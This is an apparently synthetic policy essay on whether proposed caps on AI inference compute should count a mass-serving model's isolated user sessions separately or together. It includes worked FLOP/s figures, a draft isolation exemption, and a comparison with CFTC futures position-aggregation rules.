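# Session isolation as a condition for exempting mass AI serving from compute aggregation

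## Compute-rate caps and the problem of a model that serves millions

Developers use computing power to train an AI model, in one enormous calculation that can run for months, and then to run it, which engineers call inference. Every reply requires further calculation. Engineers count the computing used for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, and measure the rate of inference in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Laws that regulate AI by the amount of computing have so far applied to training. A small group of researchers and campaigners also want to cap the rate of inference, so that no AI system could lawfully use more than a set number of FLOP/s to produce its outputs.

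Anyone drafting a compute-rate cap has to decide what counts as one system. A popular chatbot service runs millions of conversations at once on the same model. Each uses very little compute, but together they use a huge amount. Adding them up, known as aggregation, could make an ordinary consumer product illegal. Without aggregation, a developer could set a million copies of a model to work on one problem and report each copy as a separate, tiny system. One possible compromise is an isolation exemption, which counts sessions separately under the cap as long as they share no state, memory or communication. A session is one conversation or one run of an AI agent on a task.

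### Why cap the rate at all

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), expanded in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*, makes the fullest case for a rate cap. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants governments to rule out systems that outperform people across nearly all tasks. The proposal sets two hard limits, one on the total compute that goes into a model and one on how fast the finished system runs.

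The speed limit is partly meant to preserve oversight. People can supervise a system that works at roughly their own pace, checking what each component does and why, but they cannot stay meaningfully involved in one that works dramatically faster. Aguirre aims the limit at the most powerful and general components. He does not object to fast software as such, since most programs are already far quicker than people.

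The other part is that developers can get around a cap on training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list inference among four loopholes in the training thresholds, alongside fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models and model expansion. A developer can stay under the threshold and make up the difference later by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to show that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates at inference. Substituting inference compute for training compute is now routine. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute. According to *Inference Scaling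 and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI companies also consistently choose models smaller than the size that would make training cheapest for a given performance, because small models are cheaper to run.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between using extra inference to improve the answers customers get and using it within a lab's larger training programme. A rate cap that covered only public services would miss the lab's internal runs, which may use far more compute on a single problem than any customer's conversation does.

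Compute is also practical to regulate because it can be counted and depends on scarce chips from a handful of manufacturers. Aguirre concedes that it is a crude measure, since it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms may force governments to lower any limit they set, and faster chips will allow smaller and smaller clusters to reach that limit.

### The proposed numbers and the present law

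In the 2024 essay, Aguirre used example limits of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for inference. In the 2025 version, the training limit is ten times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the inference limit is ten thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both 2025 limits are adjustable.

The later version also has a lower tier, in which developers would report the compute of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually through cryptographically signed totals attached to each output. Aguirre also wants strict liability for advanced systems that are general, capable and autonomous, with an exemption for those that stay under a compute threshold at least ten times below the caps. To qualify, a company would have to supply a credible estimate of its maximum inference rate, and that estimate depends on how the company adds up its sessions.

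Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set compute thresholds. Only two, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, had a strict limit in FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* is a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with licensing from 10¹⁷.

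It is less clear that the numbers in *A Narrow Path* concern inference. *How to Catch a GPU* lists them in a table under "processing speed". ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, explained the lower one in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, as a threshold for facilities: cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a licence. If the 10¹⁹ limit works the same way, regulators need no rule about sessions, because all computation inside the building counts. But such a limit would be crude. A provider could spread one system across several buildings, and the limit would not distinguish a building that serves strangers' chats from one that runs agents on a single project. Aguirre's 10²⁰ is therefore the only hard limit of the eight that clearly applies to the rate at which an AI system produces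 its outputs, and the treatment of sessions matters most for it.

None of these numbers is law. When Ansari surveyed the main compute thresholds in September 2026, all of them attached to training:

- In the European Union, the AI Act creates a presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is in force.
- In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The government has since revoked it.
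- The United Kingdom has comparable but looser benchmarks, without a statute behind them.

Ansari found no obligation tied to inference in any of the three. California's law, which Ord also discusses, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states might check one another's claims about AI, lists the size and speed of inference compute among the things that verification could cover, but the brief is not binding. The plans for pacing AI development that AI companies put forward in late 2026 deal mainly with testing, oversight of training and limits on how capable a model may become, rather than with inference rates. Anyone who drafts a rate cap now would have to write the rule on sessions from scratch.

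### How one model serves millions

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. The provider copies that file to many machines, and ordinary use does not change it. The model therefore retains nothing from one user's conversation that it could use in the next user's, unless the provider later trains a new version on the transcripts.

Two people who talk to "the same model" often reach different copies of it. Routing software sends each request, a single call that takes in text and returns an output, to whichever machine has room. A session usually consists of several requests, and a person's second message may go to a different machine from the first. This works because the model keeps no memory between requests, and the application or the provider's servers supply the earlier conversation each time.

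Serving a request starts with prefill. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the chips process all of them together. For each token, the chips store intermediate results that later tokens will need. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, adding each token's results to the cache and using the longer text to produce the next token, until the reply is complete. Without the cache, the chips would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

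Generating text for one person at a time leaves most of a chip's computing capacity idle, because the machine has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, and the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore use batching, in which the machine fetches the weights once and applies them to the next token of dozens or hundreds of sessions in the same pass. Strangers' sessions run on the same chips, with the same weights, at the same time, but by design they do not share content, since each session's tokens draw only on that session's own KV cache.

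When a session ends, the machine can free the memory that held its KV cache, and the conversation's working state disappears. The weights are unchanged. The provider may still keep the transcript and its logs, and a memory feature may carry notes into the same person's later sessions. Many providers also use prefix caching, in which they keep the KV cache of a text and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. This can leak information between users through response times.

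### Ten million conversations at once

An ordinary service can reach the cap by serving enough users at once. Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion weights) for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read, one session runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ten million simultaneous sessions would run at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's hard limit.

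The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular provider. They leave out prefill and the extra work that long conversations cause, both of which would raise the total. But "at the same moment" refers only to sessions that are producing text, and people spend much of a conversation reading and typing. If each session generates text a tenth of the time, ten million active sessions correspond to a hundred million open ones.

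Aguirre's 2024 essay uses a much larger number for a single stream of text. It estimates that matching the speed of human text processing, about seven tokens a second, takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is at least a hundred times the compute of the session in the example, at a seventh of its speed. The estimate relies on a leaked figure of 560 teraFLOP per token for OpenAI's GPT-4. At two operations per parameter, this would imply a model that uses 280 trillion parameters for every token, so someone most likely wrote "tera" instead of "giga". With 560 gigaFLOP per token, the estimate falls to about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, in line with the example. The correction matters for a cap because it makes a single conversation a far smaller share of any limit, and so makes the service as a whole harder to compare with one conversation.

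The same arithmetic converts each proposed threshold into a number of sessions. The table's chip counts use Aguirre's rule of thumb that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s corresponds to about a thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

| Threshold | Proposal | H100 chips at full speed | Simultaneous sessions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Aguirre, limit in the 2024 version | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | ControlAI, licence for facilities | 100 | 10,000 |
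| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Aguirre, reporting in the 2025 version | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*, limit as Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate it | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Aguirre, limit in the 2025 version | 100,000 | 10 million |

Chips seldom reach full speed while generating text, so a real service would need more of them than the table shows. But a large company could obtain the hundred thousand chips in the bottom row. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and a hundred thousand is about half a percent of that. Raising the limit would let a service grow for longer before reaching it. It would also raise the amount of compute that a single, tightly connected system could lawfully use, which the cap exists to restrain.

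Total FLOP/s is the product of the compute per token, the number of tokens per second in each session, and the number of sessions. A single system could reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s without a large number of users if its model were a thousand times as large as the one in the example and ran ten thousand times as fast. Ten million agents could reach it by dividing up a research project and pooling their findings, and so could ten million people asking for recipes. The total is the same in all three cases, but only the recipe requests look harmless to someone worried about superhuman AI.

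A regulator therefore needs to know how the sessions relate to one another. Aguirre offers a starting point with the compute causal graph, the set of all computations whose change could change a given output. The people in those ten million conversations can't see what the others type, but their words pass through identical weights and often through the same chips at the same time. Under Aguirre's definition, whether they are using one system or ten million depends on how strictly one reads "could".

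## What the proposals' definitions imply for separate sessions

In a short technical appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre explains how to count compute. On one reading, its definitions count unrelated conversations separately. But the appendix's shortcut for estimating a system's speed adds all the conversations together.

### How Aguirre counts compute

The compute causal graph contains every computation that could change a given output. It includes the computation that produces a model's reply, the model's training, the preparation of its training data and any computation that went into the input. If some of that input came from another AI model, Aguirre traces back through that model's computations too, stopping only where a human "has provided a significant change to the input".

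Aguirre wants regulators to include an earlier computation in the graph if it could have affected a later one through some physical path, unless there is a "clear reason to believe" that the two are independent.

Output compute is the total compute in the graph, including training. The inference compute rate is the speed at which output compute grows over a series of outputs. If C₁ and C₂ are the output compute of two successive outputs, which appear at times t₁ and t₂, then:

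rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Training compute cancels out of the difference between C₁ and C₂ because both include all of it. The example model from the previous section uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and generates 50 tokens a second. If its training took 10²⁶ FLOP, both totals are slightly above 10²⁶, but they differ only by the 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP used for one more token. Dividing that difference by a fiftieth of a second gives 10¹³ FLOP/s.

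Two unrelated users who talk to the same model therefore share all of its training, but that training does not add to the computation rate of either conversation. If nothing else connects the conversations, each is a separate system running at one ten-millionth of Aguirre's 2025 limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### The shortcut that adds everything up

One of Aguirre's practical approximations is that a single neural network running at a steady rate has an inference compute rate of "approximately total speed of computation cluster performing the inference". For a service with ten million simultaneous sessions, this gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which equals the limit.

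The two results differ by a factor of ten million because Aguirre does not specify whose outputs make up the "series". Within one conversation, a new token appears every fiftieth of a second. If the series is every token that the service writes for anyone, ten million sessions produce 500 million tokens a second, or one every two nanoseconds. Each token still takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and dividing that by two nanoseconds gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The shortcut is accurate when a whole cluster works on one stream of output. Aguirre probably had that case in mind, since the essay is mainly about single systems that run too fast for people to supervise.

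Other passages in the essay don't settle the matter. In Aguirre's table of risk tiers, the prohibited tier covers "any model" above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which suggests adding up every copy of the same weights, wherever they run. But the hardware rules apply to clusters, and chips in a tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A company that runs one model in five data centres could get three different totals, depending on whether the regulator counts by conversation, by cluster or by model.

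### Five cases

Suppose two strangers chat with copies of the model on different machines. The chats share the weights, which cancel out, and the routing software, which may have given one person the machine the other would otherwise have had. That assignment is an earlier event with a physical path, so Aguirre's presumption of dependence applies. But because the copies are identical, a reply should not depend on which one produces it. This is a clear reason to treat the chats as independent, so they count separately.

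If the same two chats run in one batch, the software keeps their text apart, but the number of sessions in the batch can affect the order in which a chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This occasionally changes which word the model picks, which can alter the rest of the reply. One session "could" therefore change another's output, and on a literal reading it belongs in the graph. With a hundred sessions in the batch, the rate rises to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The links also spread, because sessions continually join and leave a batch. If one session makes another's reply run longer, the second stays in the batch longer and can affect a session that joins after the first has left. Over a few hours, these links could connect most of the service.

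Prefix caching creates a more substantial link. Suppose that both chats begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions from an app's developer, and that the server reuses the first chat's KV cache for the second. An error in the stored values would carry over. But the graph is made up of computations, not sessions, so the second chat takes in only the work of processing those 2,000 tokens, about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The first user's questions came later and had no effect on the cached part. A regulator could charge each session for the shared text as if the server had processed it afresh, and otherwise count the two separately. (The leak through response times, known as a side channel, is a separate problem.)

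In the fourth case, a user spends ten minutes generating text in one chat and pastes the result into another chat that is already under way. This adds the first chat's 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to the second chat's graph all at once. If thirty seconds have passed since the second chat's last output, its calculated rate is 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twenty times the normal figure, although no chip ran faster. Averaging over a longer period removes the spike. The pasted text adds 10¹³ FLOP/s when averaged over the ten minutes that the first chat took, as if the two chats had run side by side.

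If the user rewrites the text before pasting it, the first chat is not counted, because a human has changed the input. Aguirre does not define a "significant" change. Correcting a typo presumably doesn't qualify, but choosing the best of a hundred drafts might, because Aguirre's examples exclude from the count trial models that developers discard "on the basis of human judgment". If the same exclusion applied to sessions, a lab could run a million attempts at a problem, have an employee pick the one that worked, and report only that attempt's compute.

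Exempting isolated sessions would leave a serious loophole, because a lab could run many independent attempts at the same problem and use whichever one works. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that, with a randomised search method, the chance that at least one agent finds the best solution rises with the number of agents. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, a million independent attempts are almost certain to include one that works. The lab had to run the failed attempts to get the successful one, so their compute should count too.

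The last case is an agent that starts a hundred sub-agents, each of which runs at only 10¹³ FLOP/s for ten minutes and reports back. The sub-agents never communicate with one another, but the parent agent's next output depends on all their reports. Together the sub-agents use 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s averaged over the ten minutes. A regulator who checked only whether the sub-agents were isolated from one another would miss that the parent combines their work. Ten million such sub-agents could reach the 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit without communicating with one another.

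### Why the test needs a materiality threshold

Under a literal "could change the output" test, the exemption would be worthless to large providers, because they depend on batching. The test would also reward waste, since a company could avoid aggregation by running its sessions one at a time, which would take far more chips to do the same work. A rounding difference caused by batching can swap one word for another, but it is useless to everyone involved because it passes on nothing that the other user's session worked out.

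A workable rule would therefore add one session's compute to another's only if the first session can change the second's outputs by more than a stated tolerance. Setting the tolerance requires a formal measure of influence. The tolerance must also account for deliberate use, since two cooperating sessions may be able to send messages through an effect that is harmless between unrelated sessions.

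Separate sessions can also become linked over time. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* notes that it is not always clear what counts as a single run of inference. An agent may store its results, and a different agent may retrieve them later without knowing where they came from. If a month passes before that happens, an inspector who watched the service for an afternoon would miss the link.

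The same paper describes an agent that finds a good sequence of steps and then fine-tunes the model to perform the whole sequence at once. Aguirre's definitions cover this case reasonably well because training compute includes the preparation of training data, so the compute of the original sessions moves from the cap on speed to the cap on training. That works if new versions of a model come out every few months. But if a provider retrained its model every hour on the previous hour's conversations, the weights would in effect be a shared memory.

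### No published exemption

Aguirre's essay has no isolation exemption, although a provider could use its "clear reason to believe" clause to argue for counting sessions separately. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, sets out the group's plan for licensing facilities and does not mention sessions.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, defines FLOP as a measure of training and post-training. Neither its definitions nor its training rules exempt isolated sessions. An exemption is less necessary here because the treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI applications and sets no hard limit on inference speed. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical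 technology, but these are exceptions to the training limits.

The other five proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared don't fill the gap. One limits only training, and four concentrate on verification.

### A draft rule

An isolation exemption could read as follows:

1. A capped system is a session together with every session that has a material link to it. The provider measures its compute rate as an average over a fixed period, such as ten minutes.
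2. State: neither session can read or alter the other's working data. Two sessions may reuse the KV cache of text that both of them contain, if the provider charges the full cost of that text to each.
3. Memory: nothing that the provider or the customer keeps from one session, including notes, files and logs, enters the other. A new version of the model is not a link if the provider offers it to all customers, waits at least a month between versions, and counts the compute of any sessions it trained on towards the training cap.
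4. Communication: neither session can pass information to the other above the tolerance, whether directly, through a tool or website, or through a third session. Text that an unconnected person publishes or rewrites is not a link. Text that an agent posts is.
5. Orchestration: no person, organisation or program gives the two sessions parts of the same task, combines their outputs or selects among them.
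6. The provider counts sessions together until it has shown that they meet the conditions on state, memory and communication, and the customer has declared that they meet the condition on orchestration.

The month in the memory condition is a placeholder. The orchestration condition is deliberately stricter than Aguirre's definition, in which a person who changes the text breaks the chain. Under the draft, an employee who edits and passes on the work of a thousand agents is part of the system. Someone who asks two chats for a recipe and picks the better one is also part of a system, but that system runs at 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, far below the limit, so linking a few sessions too many does little harm.

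Long chains of links are more dangerous. If links fell at random, a single group would start to include a large share of all sessions once the average session had more than one link. At an average of 1.5 links, the group would contain about 58 per cent of sessions. Real links bunch together within households and companies, so the largest group in a real service would be smaller. But if reading the same AI-written web page counted as a link, millions of unrelated sessions could end up in one system. The draft therefore excludes text that unconnected people publish.

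Aguirre's presumption of dependence puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that sessions are separate. Only the provider can see inside its servers, but it can't see a person copying text between two browser windows. The customer therefore has to vouch that the orchestration condition is met, and the provider has to know who the customer is. ControlAI's compute licence would already require identity checks on customers.

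A simple default would count all the sessions in one account together. Few customers would reach the 2025 limit. If a firm's 50,000 employees all generated text at the same moment, they would use 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, half a percent of that limit. A developer that serves millions of people through one account would have to claim the exemption for them and supply its own evidence. But a thousand simultaneous sessions would reach Aguirre's 2024 limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so under that limit the default would affect ordinary businesses.

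An AI company's own internal sessions should count as one account too. According to Ansari, citing Pistillo, the EU's AI Act applies to systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but its obligations for inference remain undeveloped.

The rule also has to specify what happens when isolation fails. Suppose a fault lets two sessions out of ten million read each other's notes. If the regulator counts only those two as a single system, the total is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the provider has little reason to prevent such faults. Counting the whole service as one system would give the provider a strong reason to prevent faults, but an equally strong reason to hide them. Under that approach, a malicious customer could also shut down a service by finding a way to link two sessions.

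A better rule would count only the affected sessions together when the provider can identify them. It would count the whole service together when the provider can't identify them or built the link on purpose. Providers would then have a reason to keep good records. The regulator could also fine a provider for the fault, whatever its effect on the count.

### The case for counting the whole cluster

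A regulator could avoid this drafting by adding up everything that runs on one cluster. Scher and colleagues define a suitable unit, the "covered chip cluster", as a set of AI chips with more memory than 16 H100s or more computing capacity (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s). The chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines have more than 25 gigabits a second of total bandwidth between them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". An inspector can count chips and cables without examining the provider's software or reading anyone's conversations.

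The best argument for this rule is that a provider could change its isolation settings in minutes. A cluster that serves ten million strangers in the evening could run ten million agents on one project overnight, using the same chips and weights. An isolation exemption would let a company lawfully build a service many times larger than the cap, and the company would then have the hardware to break the cap at any time.

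A developer might not have to divert much of the service's compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer could use 100,000 times more inference compute on a small fraction of tasks and suddenly perform those tasks at the level of a new tier of model. In the running example, this would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, one per cent of the service. The paper also notes that many techniques available in early 2025 stopped benefiting from extra compute beyond a certain point. But researchers can find ways past such limits, so a regulator should not count on them to last.

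A limit on cluster size would also be easier to apply in advance than an isolation condition. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives as one reason for measuring FLOP that governments can define and enforce a threshold before anyone creates a dangerous AI. They could do the same with a limit on cluster size, but isolation would need checking for as long as the service runs.

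As with any limit on facilities, companies could get around the cluster rule by splitting their systems between buildings. A chat service would be easy to split because strangers' sessions have no need to communicate. A team of agents would be almost as easy, because agents can cooperate by exchanging text, which uses very little bandwidth. At 50 tokens a second and roughly four bytes per token, an agent writes about 1,600 bits a second. Ten million agents, divided between two buildings, could send each other every word they wrote using about 16 gigabits a second, well below the threshold of 25. The regulator could then treat the buildings as one cluster only by showing that their chips were "networked to perform workloads together". That would require an inspector to find out whether the sessions in one building were working with the sessions in the other, and the cluster rule was supposed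 to make such inspections unnecessary.

The harm from counting too much compute also depends on what the count triggers. The draft treaty requires large clusters to be monitored, and ControlAI's plan requires them to be licensed. A popular chat service can keep operating under either requirement, but not under a hard cap that counts compute in the same way.

It would make sense to use both rules. Cluster totals could determine which companies must register, report their compute and admit inspectors, while the session rule determined what counts towards the hard limit. A provider that could not demonstrate isolation would have to use its cluster's total, as in Aguirre's shortcut. A company could still make the overnight switch, but that would be illegal, and inspectors would already have access to the building.

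## A precedent in financial law: exemptions for units that do not share information

American commodity law already has a rule that adds units together by default and exempts those that can show they are separate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts a speculator may hold in a given commodity, to prevent positions large enough to distort prices. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or natural gas, on a later date at a price fixed now. A company could evade the limit by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries, so under 17 CFR 150.4 the CFTC counts the positions of companies with a common owner together, unless the companies trade independently and keep their trading hidden from each other.

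### Why the positions are added together

Anyone who controls a company's trading, or owns at least 10 per cent of the company, must count its positions as their own. Suppose the limit is 2,000 contracts and a parent company has two subsidiaries that hold 1,500 each. Each subsidiary is within the limit, but the parent must count all 3,000 contracts and is breaking the law.

Control of trading is what matters for prices, and many companies asked the CFTC to drop ownership from the test. The CFTC refused in *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), the rulemaking that produced the current text. Ownership is usually easy to establish, whereas regulators would have to investigate control case by case, and an owner might influence trading indirectly. In the draft rule for AI, the customer's account serves the same purpose as ownership. It is easy to identify but only a rough guide to whether sessions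 are working together.

The CFTC was also concerned that aggregating positions too broadly might force corporate groups to set up systems to monitor and coordinate trading across previously independent subsidiaries. An AI provider would have a similar problem if it had to work out which conversations from different users belonged together, because it would have to inspect them.

### Five conditions for separately run companies

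An owner can claim an exemption, even for a subsidiary that it owns outright, if the two companies meet five conditions:

1. Neither knows the other's trading decisions.
2. They use "separately developed and independent trading systems".
3. They have and enforce written procedures that keep each from learning about the other's trades, including security arrangements and separate physical locations.
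4. They do not share employees who control the trading decisions of either.
5. Their risk-management systems do not reveal one company's trades or strategy to the employees who control the other's trading.

The CFTC explained how it would interpret these conditions. A locked door with restricted access is generally enough to make two locations separate, even within one building, but giving people their own desks is not. Lawyers, accountants and risk managers can work for both companies if they take no part in trading decisions. Risk managers can also watch both companies' positions in real time and order reductions under rules set in advance. However, a trader who watched the other company's positions build up in real time might in effect know its trading decisions. The companies must therefore separate the people who make trading decisions, but other staff can share plenty of information.

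The condition on trading systems addresses a different danger, that two companies can coordinate without exchanging a message if they use the same system with the same settings and each knows that the other does. Industry groups wanted the condition to cover only trading "strategies", so that a corporate group could build one system for all its companies. The CFTC kept the broader word "systems", but allowed companies to share a platform that only carries out orders, as long as each decides separately what to buy and when.

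Despite these exemptions, anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add those positions together, however small their stake in each account. Otherwise, a trader could split one large bet among several funds that all made the same trades.

### Independent account controllers

An older exemption, from 1988, covers outside managers. A fund operator, bank or insurance company does not have to add its own positions to those that an independent account controller trades for its clients. The controller must make all trading decisions without day-to-day direction, and the institution may keep only the control it needs to supervise properly. If the two belong to the same group, they also need written procedures that block information sharing, and trading systems developed separately.

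Two limits on the exemption would be useful in a rule for AI. The controller's own total, across everyone it trades for, must stay within the position limits. By the same logic, a company that directs agents for many customers would count all of those agents against the cap. The exemption also does not cover physical-delivery contracts during the "spot month", when they are about to come due, presumably because a large holder then has the most power over the price. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to exempt the kinds of work it considered most dangerous, however well the provider separated the sessions.

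### How companies claim the exemption

Under the 2016 rule, the owner files a notice that describes the circumstances, and a senior officer certifies that the conditions are met. The notice takes effect on filing, without approval. The CFTC can demand evidence later and can suspend or end the exemption. An owner that qualifies but forgets to file can still do so within five business days of when it noticed, or should have noticed, the omission. An owner that wrongly believed it qualified cannot correct the mistake afterwards, even if it acted in good faith.

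Exchanges can ask for more. ICE Futures U.S., for example, requires applicants to submit an organisation chart, a list of the accounts and a copy of the written procedures, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Knowingly making a false statement in such an application is a felony.

The CFTC has repeatedly loosened the federal requirements. In 2013 it proposed that majority owners apply for the exemption and wait for a decision, with no deadline for that decision. They would also have had to show that the subsidiary's speculative positions stayed below 20 per cent of any limit. Companies objected, and the final rule treats owners of 10 per cent and 100 per cent alike.

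The requirements changed next in CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017), before anyone had to file a notice. The agency's staff agreed not to recommend enforcement against owners who filed only when asked, within five business days, and only about the positions in question. The letter narrowed the first condition to knowledge of derivatives trading. It also let some owners certify that they did not control a subsidiary's trading, instead of certifying that they could not, as the original rule required. Staff also stopped enforcing the provision on identical strategies, except against people who used such strategies to wilfully evade the limits.

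Trade associations had argued that advance notices would produce thousands of filings, most of them irrelevant, and that the CFTC might lack the resources to read them. They also complained that "substantially identical" was undefined. Several exchanges told the staff that filing on request already worked well for them.

The staff renewed the relief in 2019 and 2022. A third letter, in July 2025, extended it until the CFTC adopts a new rule on the subject. In March 2026 FIA was still asking the agency to write the relief into the regulation. The text of 150.4 therefore still requires advance notice, but the CFTC has never insisted on it.

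### Whether the barriers held

Critics doubted from the start that the conditions would stop units from sharing information. Senator Carl Levin told the CFTC that self-certification would make it virtually impossible to check in time who controlled whom. Better Markets, a public policy group, cited research that found information leaking across similar barriers inside financial conglomerates. Another group, Occupy the SEC, pointed out that companies are unlikely to report their own collusion and wanted exchanges to search market data for correlated trading. The CFTC instructed its staff to look for warning signs, such as a number of new subsidiaries or trading patterns that suggested coordination. It kept the conditions, which by its own assessment were working well for account controllers.

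The recent penalties that FIA lists don't settle the question. In 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity marketer $1.5 million for exceeding a 2,000-contract limit without an adequate system to monitor its positions. Other companies paid penalties for similar excesses, or for late or faulty paperwork. FIA describes none of these cases as a leak between companies that had claimed to be separate. Industry groups did see separation as an issue in the 2010 case against the energy trader Vitol. They cited it as evidence that the CFTC added affiliates' positions together only when their trading was under common control, but the agency rejected that reading.

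A shortage of leak cases would be weak evidence, because two traders who share information break the position limit only if their combined holdings exceed it, and regulators see the paperwork only if they have a reason to ask for it. When the CFTC's staff granted the relief in 2017, they planned to evaluate whether it hindered surveillance. They have renewed it three times, which suggests they saw no serious harm. MFA, which represents fund managers, says the relief "has functioned well for nearly eight years", but its members benefit from it.

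### Applying the conditions to AI sessions

Most of the conditions have a plausible counterpart:

| Futures rule | AI sessions | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the other's trading decisions | No text, notes or files pass from one session to another | Yes |
| Separately developed trading systems | Separately trained models | No, because sessions share weights |
| Written procedures and locked doors | Access controls and separate working memory for each session | Partly, because sessions share chips |
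| No shared staff who control trading | No common orchestrator, human or software | Yes, but the provider may not see the orchestrator |
| Risk systems that do not inform traders | Routing, billing and safety monitoring that feed nothing from one session into another | Yes |

The precedent breaks down in the second row. Sessions of one model fail the condition on trading systems outright, because every decision comes from the same weights. The provision on identical strategies would probably apply to them too. That provision is reasonable in a futures market, since accounts with the same strategy buy the same things at the same time and their effects on the price add up, whether or not they are in contact. AI sessions add up to a more powerful system only if someone puts them to work on the same problem, so the closest equivalent to an identical strategy is a shared task.

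A trade group complained to the CFTC that someone with $10,000 in each of two billion-dollar index funds might have to add up everything both funds held. The CFTC replied that the investor would add only the two personal stakes, or $20,000. A customer running agents on one problem at two AI providers could similarly count the agents at both and ignore the providers' other traffic. This count would still miss copies of a model that made matching choices without contact or a common task. The CFTC feared that kind of coordination from shared trading systems.

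AI serving also involves far more units. FIA complained in 2017 that some notices would have to list hundreds or thousands of companies, but a large AI service may run ten million sessions at once, each lasting minutes. No officer could certify each session, so the officer would have to certify the software and settings under which they all ran. If the provider had five business days to file after a request, the sessions would be long over and their KV caches gone by the time it filed, so it would need to have kept records from the start.

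But few companies could run a service anywhere near Aguirre's 2025 limit, so the complaint about thousands of irrelevant notices would not apply to them. An AI regulator could therefore require the kind of notice the CFTC gave up, both before the service opens and whenever the provider materially changes how it separates sessions.

Investigators can identify, question and prosecute traders, and fear of this probably discourages much of the information sharing that a physical barrier would prevent. They can't deter a session in the same way, and questioning the model later would be of little use because a new session has no memory of the old one. Legal responsibility therefore has to fall on the provider and the customer. However, a provider can log every word that enters a session, which is a more complete record than anyone could keep of what a trader hears.

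However, the provider claiming the exemption would also hold those logs. In futures markets, brokers report large positions to the CFTC, which can use the reports to look for affiliates that make similar trades at the same time. An AI regulator would have no such outside record of who was running which sessions, so it would depend much more on inspection.

The owner of a futures trader, like an AI provider, cannot always see what it is supposed to certify. The CFTC addressed this by applying the conditions to the other company only as far as the owner "is aware or should be aware" of its practices. A provider could similarly be responsible for links inside its own servers and for outside links it had good reason to notice, such as a thousand accounts paying with one card. The draft's customer declaration would have to cover any other links.

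One exemption in the futures rule would be dangerous to copy. It lets companies avoid adding up their positions if sharing the necessary information would create a reasonable risk of breaking the law, provided that they lack that information and submit a legal memorandum. AI providers could similarly cite privacy law to avoid comparing records about a customer they share. A customer could then exceed the cap by spreading its agents among enough providers.

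## What it means in theory for sessions not to affect each other

The draft exemption lets one session influence another up to a tolerance, but it gives no unit or number for that tolerance. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1970s. They found complete separation easy to define but impractical to build, so security standards came to limit how many bits could leak per second.

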